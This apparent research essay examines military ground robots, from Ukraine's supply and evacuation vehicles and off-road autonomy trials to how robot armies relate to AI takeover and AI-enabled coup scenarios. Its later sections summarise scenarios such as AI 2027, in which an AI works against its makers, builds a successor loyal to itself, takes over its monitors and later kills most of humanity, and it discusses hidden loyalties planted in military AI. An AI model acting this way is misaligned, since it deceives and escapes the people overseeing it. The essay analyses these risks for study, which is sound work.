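Ukraine's robots suit a war in which the army is short of people, the front moves slowly, and supply parties must repeatedly use the same routes under constant observation. A machine that averages 2 km an hour is useful in those conditions, but would be much less useful to an armoured brigade advancing 40 km in a day. An army fighting overseas would also have to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. Bidochko therefore expects other armies to copy the supporting system more easily than the results, and thinks the small countries on NATO's eastern border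 have the most to gain from robotic supply.

In peacetime, Ukraine would lose most of its reason to buy robots, because a lorry with a driver is faster and would not be under fire. It would also avoid most of its robot losses. If Ukraine kept buying 22,000 robots a year and each lasted ten years, it would eventually have 220,000, or 20% of a force that also had 880,000 people. At 50,000 a year, the share would pass a quarter within six years. Robots are therefore a small share of Ukraine's force by count mainly because they are lost so quickly, though Ukraine would be unlikely to order so many if it weren't losing them.

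The speed of the change is probably the most useful evidence for other armies. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, no Ukrainian company made ground robots, according to UNITED24 Media. The government first paid for them in November 2024, and two years later they were making more than 1,000 supply and evacuation trips a day. A Western army with more money and a larger industry might match that within a few years of entering a similar war, even if it had bought few ground robots beforehand. It is therefore quite plausible that robots could do a large share of supply work for an army at war in the 2030s. Ground robots alone would still be unlikely to make up a quarter of the force by count, because the war would keep destroying them.

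## Why are ground forces slower to automate than air and naval forces?

Ground robots lag behind drones and uncrewed boats mainly because terrain traps or overturns them, hides what lies ahead and blocks radio signals. A stuck robot stays put until someone frees it. Armies also do far more of their work among civilians than navies and air forces do. Software has made off-road driving much easier since 2020, but it can help less with blocked radio signals, repairs and dealing with civilians.

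Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* reports a March 2025 speech by General James Rainey of Army Futures Command. He said that over 20 years drones had spared people from scouting enemy positions and from flying the aircraft that drop large precision weapons, but that the army was still looking for something to lighten the load in ground combat.

### Mud, grass and barbed wire

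A drone above the treetops meets few obstacles, and apart from the wind, the air is much the same everywhere. A UGV is constantly in contact with the ground, so its software must predict whether each patch will support it, slow it down or tip it over. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles* lists other difficulties, including hundreds of obstacles, incomplete maps and the lack of roads or driving rules.

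Stuart Young managed RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), the off-road driving programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, he says that even the best available maps leave out details that matter to a vehicle. At one site, his teams came across barbed wire fences, which their software had no category for. He doesn't expect ever to have as much data as self-driving car makers do, because terrain varies too much.

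Off-road driving is harder to automate at higher speeds. Off-road software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took half a second to turn sensor readings into a map of where the vehicle could go, according to *RoadRunner M&M* (2024). At 48 km/h, a vehicle covers nearly 7 metres in that time, before it starts to brake. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale self-driving truck that travels at 22 to 36 km/h, notes that at such speeds an error in the terrain map causes a crash instead of a detour.

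Vegetation is difficult for software that assesses terrain by shape alone, because tall grass looks like a wall. Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, sent a wheeled robot five times round a 1,277-metre route. With shape-based software, it drove itself across the whole car park but only 23% of the woods and 12% of the grass. They then had it use GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, whenever it could find no path. The model used laser images of the blocked area to estimate how much the ground would shake the robot, drain its battery and make its wheels slip. With this addition, the robot drove itself over all the grass and 93% of the woods, and the average distance between human interventions rose from 69 to 413 metres.

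Nobody had trained GPT-5 for this job. If general AI models can judge unfamiliar ground, the shortage of off-road data matters less than Young feared. But a lap took 65 minutes, at about 1.2 km/h, and the robot needed a connection to OpenAI's servers. A combat robot would need a faster model that runs on board.

Ground robots need traction, which software can't provide. In a long-distance test described in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), five of the eight interventions happened because the robot's ordinary tyres slipped on wet ground.

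In his best-known remark on robots, which is also about mud, Rainey said there might someday be a robot tank that could do 70 km/h in six feet of it, but "that ain't happening anytime soon", according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s not translating’: Army general says to focus on realistic robotic integration*. No crewed tank can do that either, so it would be a poor test of robots. Rainey was complaining that such ambitions had kept the army from using simpler machines that it could already buy. He was just as impatient with modest demonstrations that failed, such as one in which a truck that was supposed to follow another round a car park ran over the kerb.

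### RACER and other off-road tests

RACER ran from 2021 until early 2026. It aimed to let driverless vehicles keep up with an M1 Abrams tank, which Young estimated averages about 28 km/h cross-country. DARPA set a first-phase goal of 18 km/h with one human intervention every 2 km, and a second-phase goal of 29 km/h with one every 10 km.

DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports that the teams' autonomous vehicles drove 246 miles (396 km) through the Mojave Desert in 24.6 hours in March 2023. They averaged 16 km/h, a little below the first goal, and reached a top speed of about 40 km/h. A safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes a harder test in Texas in late 2023. Uncrewed vehicles covered more than 150 miles at up to 48 km/h, crossing creeks and ditches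 on terrain the teams had never seen, and did equally well at night.

DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) reports that engineers can now retrain the software for a new environment in a day instead of weeks. It doesn't give an average speed or an intervention rate for the final tests, so it isn't clear whether RACER met its second-phase goal.

Researchers have published more exact figures for single routes. *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025) tested a system that uses cameras to choose a heading well before the vehicle's laser sensors can map the way. The tests used RACER's 12-ton tracked vehicle. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of its software on a full-size all-terrain vehicle in snow. The table lists these results alongside those from the Mojave test and the robot that consulted GPT-5.

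| Vehicle and course | Average speed | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|
| RACER's 2-ton vehicles, Mojave Desert, 396 km | 16 km/h | Not published |
| RACER's 12-ton vehicle, wooded hills, 1.4 km | 18 km/h | None, in a single run |
| All-terrain vehicle, snow, 1.4 km | 16–19 km/h | 1 to 4, depending on the software |
| Wheeled robot with GPT-5, mixed ground, 1.3 km | 1.2 km/h | 3 per lap |

The courses differ too much to show a trend, but none of the average speeds is close to the Abrams's 28 km/h. The best result in the snow was one intervention every 1.4 km, a rate at which a 10 km supply run would need about seven. The snow tests also showed a trade-off between speed and safety. Some versions of the software misread traffic cones, which had not appeared in training. A more cautious version drove round the cones and hit nothing, but it was slower than two of the other three.

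Drones can help UGVs catch up by scouting the route ahead. *When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe et al., 2026) describes software that calls a drone only when it predicts that a view from above would improve the route. On the easiest of three simulated courses, the drone's help cut the average mission time from 128 seconds to 108, including the flight, and halved the number of interventions. The method also worked in field tests over about 2 km. If armies adopt it widely, improving their ground robots will also mean using more aerial ones.

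### Radio links

On flat, bare ground, two antennas can reach each other from up to roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres apart, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A robot with its antenna 1 metre up can therefore be about 12 km from an operator with a 4-metre mast, while a drone 100 metres up could be 49 km from the same mast. Hills, woods and buildings often cut the robot's range to a few kilometres or less, but the drone can usually fly high enough for its signal to pass over them.

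Jamming gets worse as a ground robot approaches the enemy. In open space, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. If a robot is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's when it reaches the robot. Switching frequencies and using directional antennas help. Small attack drones face the same problem, but only for minutes, whereas a ground robot may spend hours near the front.

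A drone can relay the signal, but its battery soon runs out. A tethered drone, which draws power through a cable from a vehicle, stays up longer but gives away the vehicle's position. Fibre-optic cable can't be jammed and emits no radio waves for the enemy to detect. However, the robot has to lay it along the ground, where trees can snag it and shells or other vehicles can cut it. The length of the spool also limits how far the robot can go.

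Onboard autonomy is the most complete remedy for losing a radio link, because the robot can keep driving on its own. RACER's software needs neither satellite navigation nor a route mapped in advance. But peacetime safety rules can remove this advantage. The small truck in *AlphaTruck* has an emergency stop that cuts motor power as soon as its radio link drops. That is sensible on a test site, but in war a jammer could stop every vehicle built that way.

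### Stuck and broken machines

When a cheap drone fails, it falls and its operator launches another, but a broken UGV may be carrying a wounded soldier or blocking the only track. In most of the tests above, an intervention meant that a safety operator briefly took over. If remote control fails at the front, soldiers must either abandon the robot or walk out to it and take the risk it was meant to spare them.

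Many breakdowns are hardware failures rather than faults in the driving software. Hot weather slowed the small truck's computer enough to cause navigation failures, and once disabled its router and cut the radio link. The truck also rolled over and damaged its sensors. Its builders found a replacement gear locally within two hours, but they have to order its $1,000 laser sensor well in advance. Colonel Kevin Bradley, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants future army leaders to learn to build and repair robots, write code and manage radio networks, skills that infantry units have not usually needed.

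In 2025, Rainey proposed buying robots that were either "expensive and exquisite" or "cheap and mass", and not spending most of the money on the 80% in between. An army can abandon a cheap robot in a ditch, as Ukraine's army already does.

### Power and endurance

Ground robots have better endurance than drones. A drone uses power just to stay in the air, while a parked UGV can watch a road for days on very little. Young told AFCEA that ground vehicles would be more persistent for this reason. The ULTRA, an off-road vehicle made by Overland AI, carries 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) for 100 miles at 20 mph, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*. It can therefore drive for five hours with a far heavier load than most battlefield drones can carry.

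Autonomy uses some of that power. NASA's test vehicle ran its software on four desktop graphics cards, which draw too much power for a small battery-powered robot. Triest and colleagues ran theirs on one powerful laptop, so the power required appears to be falling.

### Operators per robot

RACER's goals give a rough idea of how many robots one person could look after. Suppose each intervention takes an operator three minutes. At 18 km/h with one intervention every 2 km, a robot needs help nine times per hour of driving, which takes 27 minutes. With those stops included, the hour of driving takes 87 minutes, and the operator is busy for 27 of them, so one person could manage three robots at most. At 29 km/h with one intervention every 10 km, the limit would be seven. Real numbers would be lower, because two robots will sometimes get stuck at once and someone must approve any use of weapons.

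Planning takes much less time. Defense and Munitions reports that soldiers using Overland AI's software planned simultaneous missions for two vehicles, with more than 20 checkpoints, in under three minutes. Small drones also need many operators, as the brigade at Fort Polk found, and this slows automation in the air too. But most drones spend far less time on each mission than ground vehicles do.

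### Army tasks, from most to least automated

Armies publish too little to rank their tasks exactly by ease of automation, but trials and the war in Ukraine suggest that supply comes first. American supply trials have been encouraging. ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) carries Overland AI's account of an exercise in which four of its ULTRA vehicles worked over distances of more than 10 km. The Defense Post reports that they roughly halved resupply times. People still load the vehicles, plan the routes and repair breakdowns. Rainey thought a robot could also carry four stretchers, but someone has to find the wounded, treat them and lift them aboard.

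Mine clearing suits robots because it is short, repetitive and extremely dangerous. In October 2025, American engineers used RACER's heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that blasts a path through a minefield. In Morocco in 2026, two ULTRAs got past ditches, tank walls and minefields, according to the company's account in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*. Chris Higgins of Overland AI told Joint Base San Antonio that the aim is for robots to go through the breach first. Engineers still choose where to breach, prepare the charges and check that the lane is safe.

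Reconnaissance would rank first if aerial drones counted, but robotic reconnaissance on the ground is newer. In November 2025 a US cavalry regiment used RACER vehicles as scouts in a mock battle, with soldiers choosing the missions. Young said that such robots could replace people who now go 12 to 15 km into enemy territory. Young also called detecting and avoiding enemy forces a "next-level skill" that RACER had not focused on earlier in the programme.

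In fire support, robots mostly serve as mobile launchers. The US Marine Corps has designed one that carries anti-ship missiles on a light truck chassis, and Rainey suggested putting exploding drones on robots that accompany tanks. A launcher can park, fire and move along a planned route, so it needs less autonomy than a scout. People find most targets, approve the attack and reload the weapon.

Assault is much less automated, and even Ukraine's most experienced robot units carry out few assaults. Attackers have to react when the enemy does something unexpected, usually where jamming is worst. Rainey considered fast-moving armoured units "more challenging" to automate than light infantry, and expected the armoured units' first robots to help in defensive positions.

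When troops clear a building, robots can go in first. Rainey said the experimental platoon at Fort Moore had practised this, using some machines to make smoke and others to go inside and send back a floor plan. This spares soldiers some of the worst surprises. But walls weaken radio signals, and stairs, closed doors and rubble stop many machines. Soldiers must still follow to search rooms and decide whether the people inside are fighters, prisoners or residents.

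Robots may be able to hold ground for long periods, but they still depend on people. The Ukrainian robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days would have needed remote operators and fresh supplies. General Walker, the head of the British Army, planned to argue in June 2026 that "Only armies seize and hold ground, and only armies remain when wars end", according to Nation.Cymru's *Head of Army lays out ambitions to ‘strike deep, defend forward’*. He was contrasting armies with air and naval forces, so it doesn't follow that only soldiers can hold ground. But a force that stays after the fighting has to deal with the people who live there.

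Controlling a population is therefore the hardest task to automate. Cameras and drones can watch a street, scanners can check vehicles and software can help identify faces. But no robot in the trials described here searched a person, made an arrest or settled an argument at a checkpoint. Such work requires dexterity, language and judgement about what a frightened or angry person will do next. When the robot in the GPT-5 experiment met a human dummy, it stopped and asked for help. That is the right behaviour for a delivery robot, but a checkpoint robot that did the same would need help with every visitor.

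### Is the gap with the air closing?

*Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (Hartman, Philips and Panter, 2026), a podcast discussion, states in its introduction that ground autonomy long lagged well behind air autonomy, but that the gap "is starting to close". Ryan Hartman and Scott Philips work for companies in the field, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The gap is probably closing for supply and mine clearing, where robots have moved from demonstrations to regular use in Ukraine and to large exercises in the United States. There is much less evidence that it is closing for tasks that bring soldiers face to face with people.

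Better software can close the gap in driving quite quickly, since an army can install a new version in every compatible vehicle. It takes longer to supply tyres, batteries and spare parts and to train mechanics. An army could therefore have robots that drive nearly as well as people several years before it has enough of them, and the support they need, to make up a quarter of its force.

### A quarter of the navy

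A large robotic share is easier to reach at sea because it takes far fewer machines. Milley's naval plan of December 2020, reported by The Jakarta Post, called for 500 vessels by 2045, a quarter of them uncrewed. That is 125 uncrewed ships, or about five a year over 25 years. The US Army would need 150,000 UGVs, 1,200 times as many machines, to become a quarter robotic by count.

This comparison overstates the navy's lead because it counts ships for the navy but people for the army. Measured against roughly 330,000 sailors, 125 uncrewed ships would be only 0.04% of the force. They might not replace any sailors, either. If the fleet grew from 300 to 500 ships and 125 of the new ones were uncrewed, the number of crewed ships would still rise to 375. But a navy fights with ships, so that fleet could reasonably be called a quarter robotic, whereas an army that bought 125 UGVs could not.

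The open sea also suits uncrewed ships. They rarely need to detect whether the surface ahead will bear their weight, and they have room for large engines, fuel tanks and satellite antennas. But they are harder to repair than land vehicles because they may be days from the nearest mechanic, and coastal waters are crowded.

Ships alone would not fulfil Milley's later forecast for the whole US military, because their target date is 2045 and his forecast is for 2039. But with enough aerial drones as well, the US military could be a third robotic by count while the army still relied on soldiers to take towns and run checkpoints.

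## How do the predictions compare with the timelines of AI takeover scenarios?

In the best-known scenario of an AI takeover, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Milley's last forecast is for far fewer robots, by 2034 to 2039. The timelines differ because none of the officers assumed human-level AI, whereas in the scenario AI first outperforms human experts, then designs the robots and runs the factories. People lose control about a year before robots are produced in large numbers, so an army's robotic share is a poor guide to how close a takeover is.

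In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. Robots could play a part in both.

### The robots in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027. By October, its newest system, Agent-4, shows signs of working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

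In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and military leaders. According to the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The robot build-up does not begin until 2028, after the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own side about the other side's new weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules.

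By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month. They use some of their capacity to make weapons, but most of it to build more capacity. The two countries' AIs arrange a sham peace in 2029, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Drones are left to deal with the few survivors, so even in this scenario a robot army does not carry out the decisive attack.

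The robots come sooner in the "slowdown" ending, where OpenBrain goes back to AI whose reasoning people can read. According to AI 2027, the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts converting factories in February 2028 and expects output of various kinds of robot to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. Most of the robots work in factories and on construction sites, though the Pentagon gets first priority. A treaty with China then slows the arms build-up. People stay in charge through a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, who might refuse to give up their power.

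In this ending, the robot army is still "much smaller than human armies" in May 2028, even though superintelligent AI is already at work. That probably puts the robotic share below Milley's range, which starts at one robot for every three people.

### Which of these are forecasts?

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story and meant to be accurate. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of this kind, although their median dates were later. They say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. They also warn that from October 2027 onwards they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. All the robots appear in that later, less certain part. The slowdown ending is more speculative still, because they wrote the race ending first,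 as the more plausible one, and then looked for the most likely way people could have stayed in control.

The project has since moved its dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

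The dates moved earlier again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

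Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR put Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors.

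Both milestones concern mental work. In the race ending, about a year passes between the arrival of Agent-5 and the production of a million robots a month. If AI as capable as Agent-5 appeared at the end of 2027 and the same delay followed, the robots would come at the end of 2028, as in the original story. But the forecast changed because of evidence about AI research, which is almost no help in estimating how fast car factories can be converted to make robots.

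Other well-known timelines are not forecasts. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) tells of an AI that secretly gains control of its makers' computers, starts a war between major powers and takes over the world with the help of human collaborators and hidden industrial bases. Clymer calls the story his "worst nightmare" but says it is "not a prediction", since he expects AI progress to be slower and easier to control. Kokotajlo's team published another scenario in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal for about a decade of slower development, so its date reflects what the team would like to happen.

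| Source | Kind of claim | Advanced AI | Robots | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 2020 | Hedged guess | Not assumed | 30,000 in a British army of the 2030s | Kept |
| Milley, 2024 | Guess | Not assumed | 25% to a third of the US military, 2034–2039 | Kept, as he would prefer |
| AI 2027, race ending | Forecast told as a story | Superhuman in 2027 | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Lost around the end of 2027, takeover in 2030 |
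| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Best guess at how people could keep control | Superintelligence in April 2028 | A million a month projected for mid-2028 | Kept by a small committee |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Forecast | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Not part of either milestone | Not part of either milestone |
| Clymer | Illustrative story | Within two years of early 2025 | Hidden industrial bases | Lost within the same two years |

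### Buying robots and growing them

The officers thought about robots as things that armies buy. If an army spends the same sum every year, its fleet grows until purchases only replace the machines that wear out. The fleet then stays at

fleet = yearly spending × lifetime in years / price per robot.

By this formula, $450 million a year could sustain the 150,000 cheap robots that would make the US Army a quarter robotic. To double the fleet, legislators must double the budget, or engineers must halve the price or double the robots' lifetime. In this model, AI makes each robot more useful but does not change how the fleet grows.

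In AI 2027, by contrast, robots help to build the factories that make more robots. If the whole system can reproduce itself in D years, output after t years is

output = starting output × 2^(t/D).

Defence budgets don't limit the expansion, because investors put trillions of dollars into the zones and the robots also serve the civilian economy. AI contributes long before robots have good hands, so the first stage relies on ordinary human labour under AI management. The AI designs the machines, phones suppliers to track parts, and watches factory workers through cameras to tell them how to install each piece of equipment.

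If the scenario is right, Milley's forecast is much too cautious. Even if output stayed at a million robots a month from the start of 2029, the factories would have made 60 million by the end of 2033. If the US military received 1% of them and kept them all working, it would have 600,000 robots alongside 1.2 million people. Robots would then make up a third of the force before the period in Milley's forecast began. If the scenario is wrong about AI or about factories, his forecast still depends on budgets, prices and losses.

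### From 22,000 robots a year to a million

Ukraine's 22,000 orders for 2026 are a convenient starting point for projecting ground robot production. Output would have to grow about 45-fold, or double about 5.5 times, to reach a million a year. If it doubles once a year from the end of 2026, it will pass a million a year in mid-2032.

The scenario's million a month is 12 million a year, which takes 9.1 doublings. The table gives the dates for different speeds.

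| Time to double | A million a year | A million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | Start of 2038 | Early 2045 |
| One year | Mid-2032 | Early 2036 |
| Six months | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Three months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

Ukraine's figure would have to double about every 11 weeks to reach a million a month by the end of 2028. The comparison is rough because Ukraine's figure covers simple ground vehicles in one country, while the scenario's robots include humanoids and assembly-line machines.

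Yearly doubling is conceivable. Ukraine's robot orders nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, although one doubling during a war is weak evidence of a trend. If orders kept doubling every year, they would reach 1.17 million new robots a year by autumn 2032, two years before Milley's period begins. Ukraine would need that many each year for robots to make up a quarter of its force. At $10,000 to $30,000 each, they would cost $12 billion to $35 billion a year. Unless prices fell a long way, an army that buys its robots would probably run out of money to keep doubling its orders.

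The scenario's early date depends more on a large starting point than on fast doubling. AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy cut off from the human one would take about a year to double, and somewhat less if the two could trade. At that speed, the world's present robot makers could not produce a million robots a month by 2028. Converted car factories start at 100,000 a month, so they need only 3.3 doublings to reach a million, and they have to be converted only once. The date therefore depends mainly on how fast a car factory can switch to making robots.

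### Could production grow that fast?

The scenario's historical comparison is the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. This supports the idea that such a conversion is possible, but not the scenario's timetable. American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, and the country's arms output took nearly two more years to peak. The scenario allows about five months to go from buying the factories to making a million robots a month. It attributes the faster pace to superintelligent AI directing the whole process, yet it also describes the bottleneck as "physical", because people still have to buy, move and assemble the equipment.

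They also point out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests to them that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in about the same time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factory makes cars rather than more factories, and it depends on outside suppliers for its steel, presses, chips and electricity. For the economy to double, mines, power stations and chip plants must double too. They also cite insects and bacteria, which reproduce far faster, as a sign that a year could be an overestimate. These organisms prove that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build industrial machinery that works like them.

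*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discuss when AI might become "self-sufficient", meaning it has enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

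Lee's case rests on how slowly working robots have spread. He visited a company whose small robots delivered lunches on a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no great breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, and he doesn't think the good prototype exists yet. Human hands are much better than robot hands at touch and fine control, and a robot wouldn't be worth owning if its elbow motor failed every week.

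Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful almost at once. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. She asked Lee whether people should extrapolate from output, as they do with solar panels and batteries, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but said that the time needed to make robots reliable is not.

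The two are closer on speed than their dates imply. If companies made 10,000 usable humanoids this year and doubled output annually, they would have made over five million by the end of the ninth year and over 100 million by the end of the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so the nine-year total fits her ten-year forecast. Reaching 100 million in fourteen years also fits Lee's range of 10 to 20. They differ mainly on whether the first year of that doubling has begun, and on how many jobs would still need a person at the end of it.

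Making an army partly robotic is easier than building AI that can sustain itself without people. A supply robot needs wheels and a motor but no humanlike hand, and a force can be a quarter robotic while people load, repair and rescue every machine. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. Ukraine now uses its UGVs in a similar way. Lee's scepticism about self-sufficient AI is therefore compatible with Milley's forecast.

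Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, doubts that armed forces would hand over control quickly even if they had the machines. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow, is probably decades away. Warships have had defences that can shoot down missiles automatically since at least the 1980s, but navies have rarely used the automatic mode in a conflict. Scharre expects automated fighting to spread gradually from this narrow use to whole fronts, with thousands of drones on each side coordinating their own movements. Drones in Ukraine do not yet do this.

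Scharre bases his dates on how armies have adopted past inventions. In AI 2027, generals set aside their discomfort within months because a superintelligent adviser tells them that the enemy is about to overtake them. Scharre's approach has better historical support, but he spoke a year before METR's estimate, and no general has ever had such an adviser. Faster AI research would greatly shorten the time it takes to design weapons, but it would have less effect on the time commanders need to test them, train with them and decide to trust them.

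A million robots a month by the end of 2028 looks very unlikely, even if the AI arrives on the schedule of the November update. As of December 2026, the converted factories would have to reach full output within two years, and nobody has announced a conversion near that scale. A million a year sometime in the 2030s is far more plausible. Ordinary growth could achieve it with enough funding, and very capable AI would make it likely.

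### Would a quarter of an army matter?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that robots in a partly automated army could threaten a government, because plotters have historically succeeded with "just a few battalions" when they could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. Three battalions of 700 would be about 2% of today's British Army, or less than 0.2% of the 1.2 million people on active duty in the US military. By this reasoning, an army's robots could become dangerous long before their share reached Carter's or Milley's figure.

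The report's main concern is that robots could replace soldiers who would refuse to help someone seize power. Anyone attempting this today has to persuade many people to take part, and in mature democracies those people stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. Robots could remove this check if they obeyed a single leader, if their makers had given them a hidden loyalty, or if an outsider took control of them. Forethought worries most about military AI that is widely deployed and fully autonomous, so that it can completely replace soldiers.

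Ukraine's supply robots meet only the second condition. Most carry no weapons, and each needs roughly one operator. A plotter who wanted to use 5,000 of them would have to win over about 5,000 people, who would be more useful to a coup if they carried rifles instead. With an autonomous armed force, a plotter would not need to win over one person per robot, as the table shows for Carter's army, which includes 90,000 people. The operator numbers assume one full-time operator for each remotely controlled robot.

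| Robot force | Count share | Whose cooperation a plotter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 remotely controlled supply robots | 25% | About 30,000 operators, for robots that can't fight |
| 30,000 remotely controlled armed robots | 25% | About 30,000 operators |
| 3,000 autonomous armed robots under one command | 3% | Whoever controls the command system |

The smallest of these forces is the most dangerous to a government. None of the generals' figures measures the robotic share that matters for this danger, which is the part of an army's fighting power that can act without the consent of many people. That share depends on how many separate authorities control the machines.

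Past coups show that a small force can be enough, but they are a weak guide to how many robots a coup would need. Small forces often won because other units stood aside, either from sympathy or because they thought the outcome was settled. Soldiers may hesitate to fire on comrades, but they would have less reason to spare a robot, so three battalions' worth of machines might meet more resistance than three battalions of people. On the other hand, robots would not desert or lose their nerve, and a plotter could use AI to make the coup look as if it had already succeeded.

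A large remotely controlled fleet also deserves some concern because better software can make its vehicles more autonomous without new hardware. An army with 30,000 armed, remotely controlled robots might make many of them autonomous within a few years. This is the best argument for caring about the count share, but it applies to armed machines with suitable sensors and computers, not to most of the simple load carriers that Ukraine buys.

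Forethought noted in its April 2025 report that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. That period overlaps with the start of Milley's range. If both forecasts came true, armies would be buying robots in large numbers just as AI became able to run them without operators, and the decisions governments make about control in the next few years would matter a great deal.

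Some of the report's safeguards are ordinary procurement choices. It recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems can't spread to the whole force. Mixed fleets of robots are hard to repair and cost more to maintain than one excellent system used for everything, but separate control software from several companies would offer some protection against hidden loyalties.

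A low robotic share does not rule out an AI-enabled coup. The report also describes leaders using AI for political strategy, propaganda and surveillance, and companies or officials using automated factories to secretly build their own force. Neither requires the army to have already bought robots. The secret build-up depends on the same rapid production that Cotra and Lee disagree about, so it is less of a danger if Lee is right.

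### A coup by people and a takeover by AI

A coup leader wants obedient machines, whereas in an AI takeover the machines pursue their own aims. The same robots could be used for either, but a precaution against one can increase the risk of the other. A robot that always obeys its lawful commander can't join a machine rebellion, but it will help that commander overthrow parliament if ordered to. Forethought therefore wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal. To do so, the AI must judge for itself what is legal, and people must be able to trust its judgement.

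A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. If a coup leader relied on AI that only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. An observer might not be able to tell at first which of the two had happened.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written that large robot armies moderately raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, mainly because they would make a violent takeover easier. He thinks the same of large numbers of robots in general, including civilian ones. He also sees a weaker argument that robot armies could lower the risk, because they might make less intelligent AI useful for defence sooner and so reduce countries' need to build more powerful and more dangerous systems. He thinks narrow military uses of AI, such as finding targets, have little direct effect, although they could set bad precedents.

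"Moderately" seems right, because the scenarios suggest that AI could gain power without military robots. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power by giving excellent advice, winning trust and taking over the systems that were supposed to monitor it. It judges that an open coup at the end of 2027 would be risky, since people could probably still switch it off. Robots later secure its position. The AI in Clymer's story also has human collaborators. These scenarios are fictional and don't prove what would happen, but they show that a takeover without a robot army is at least coherent.

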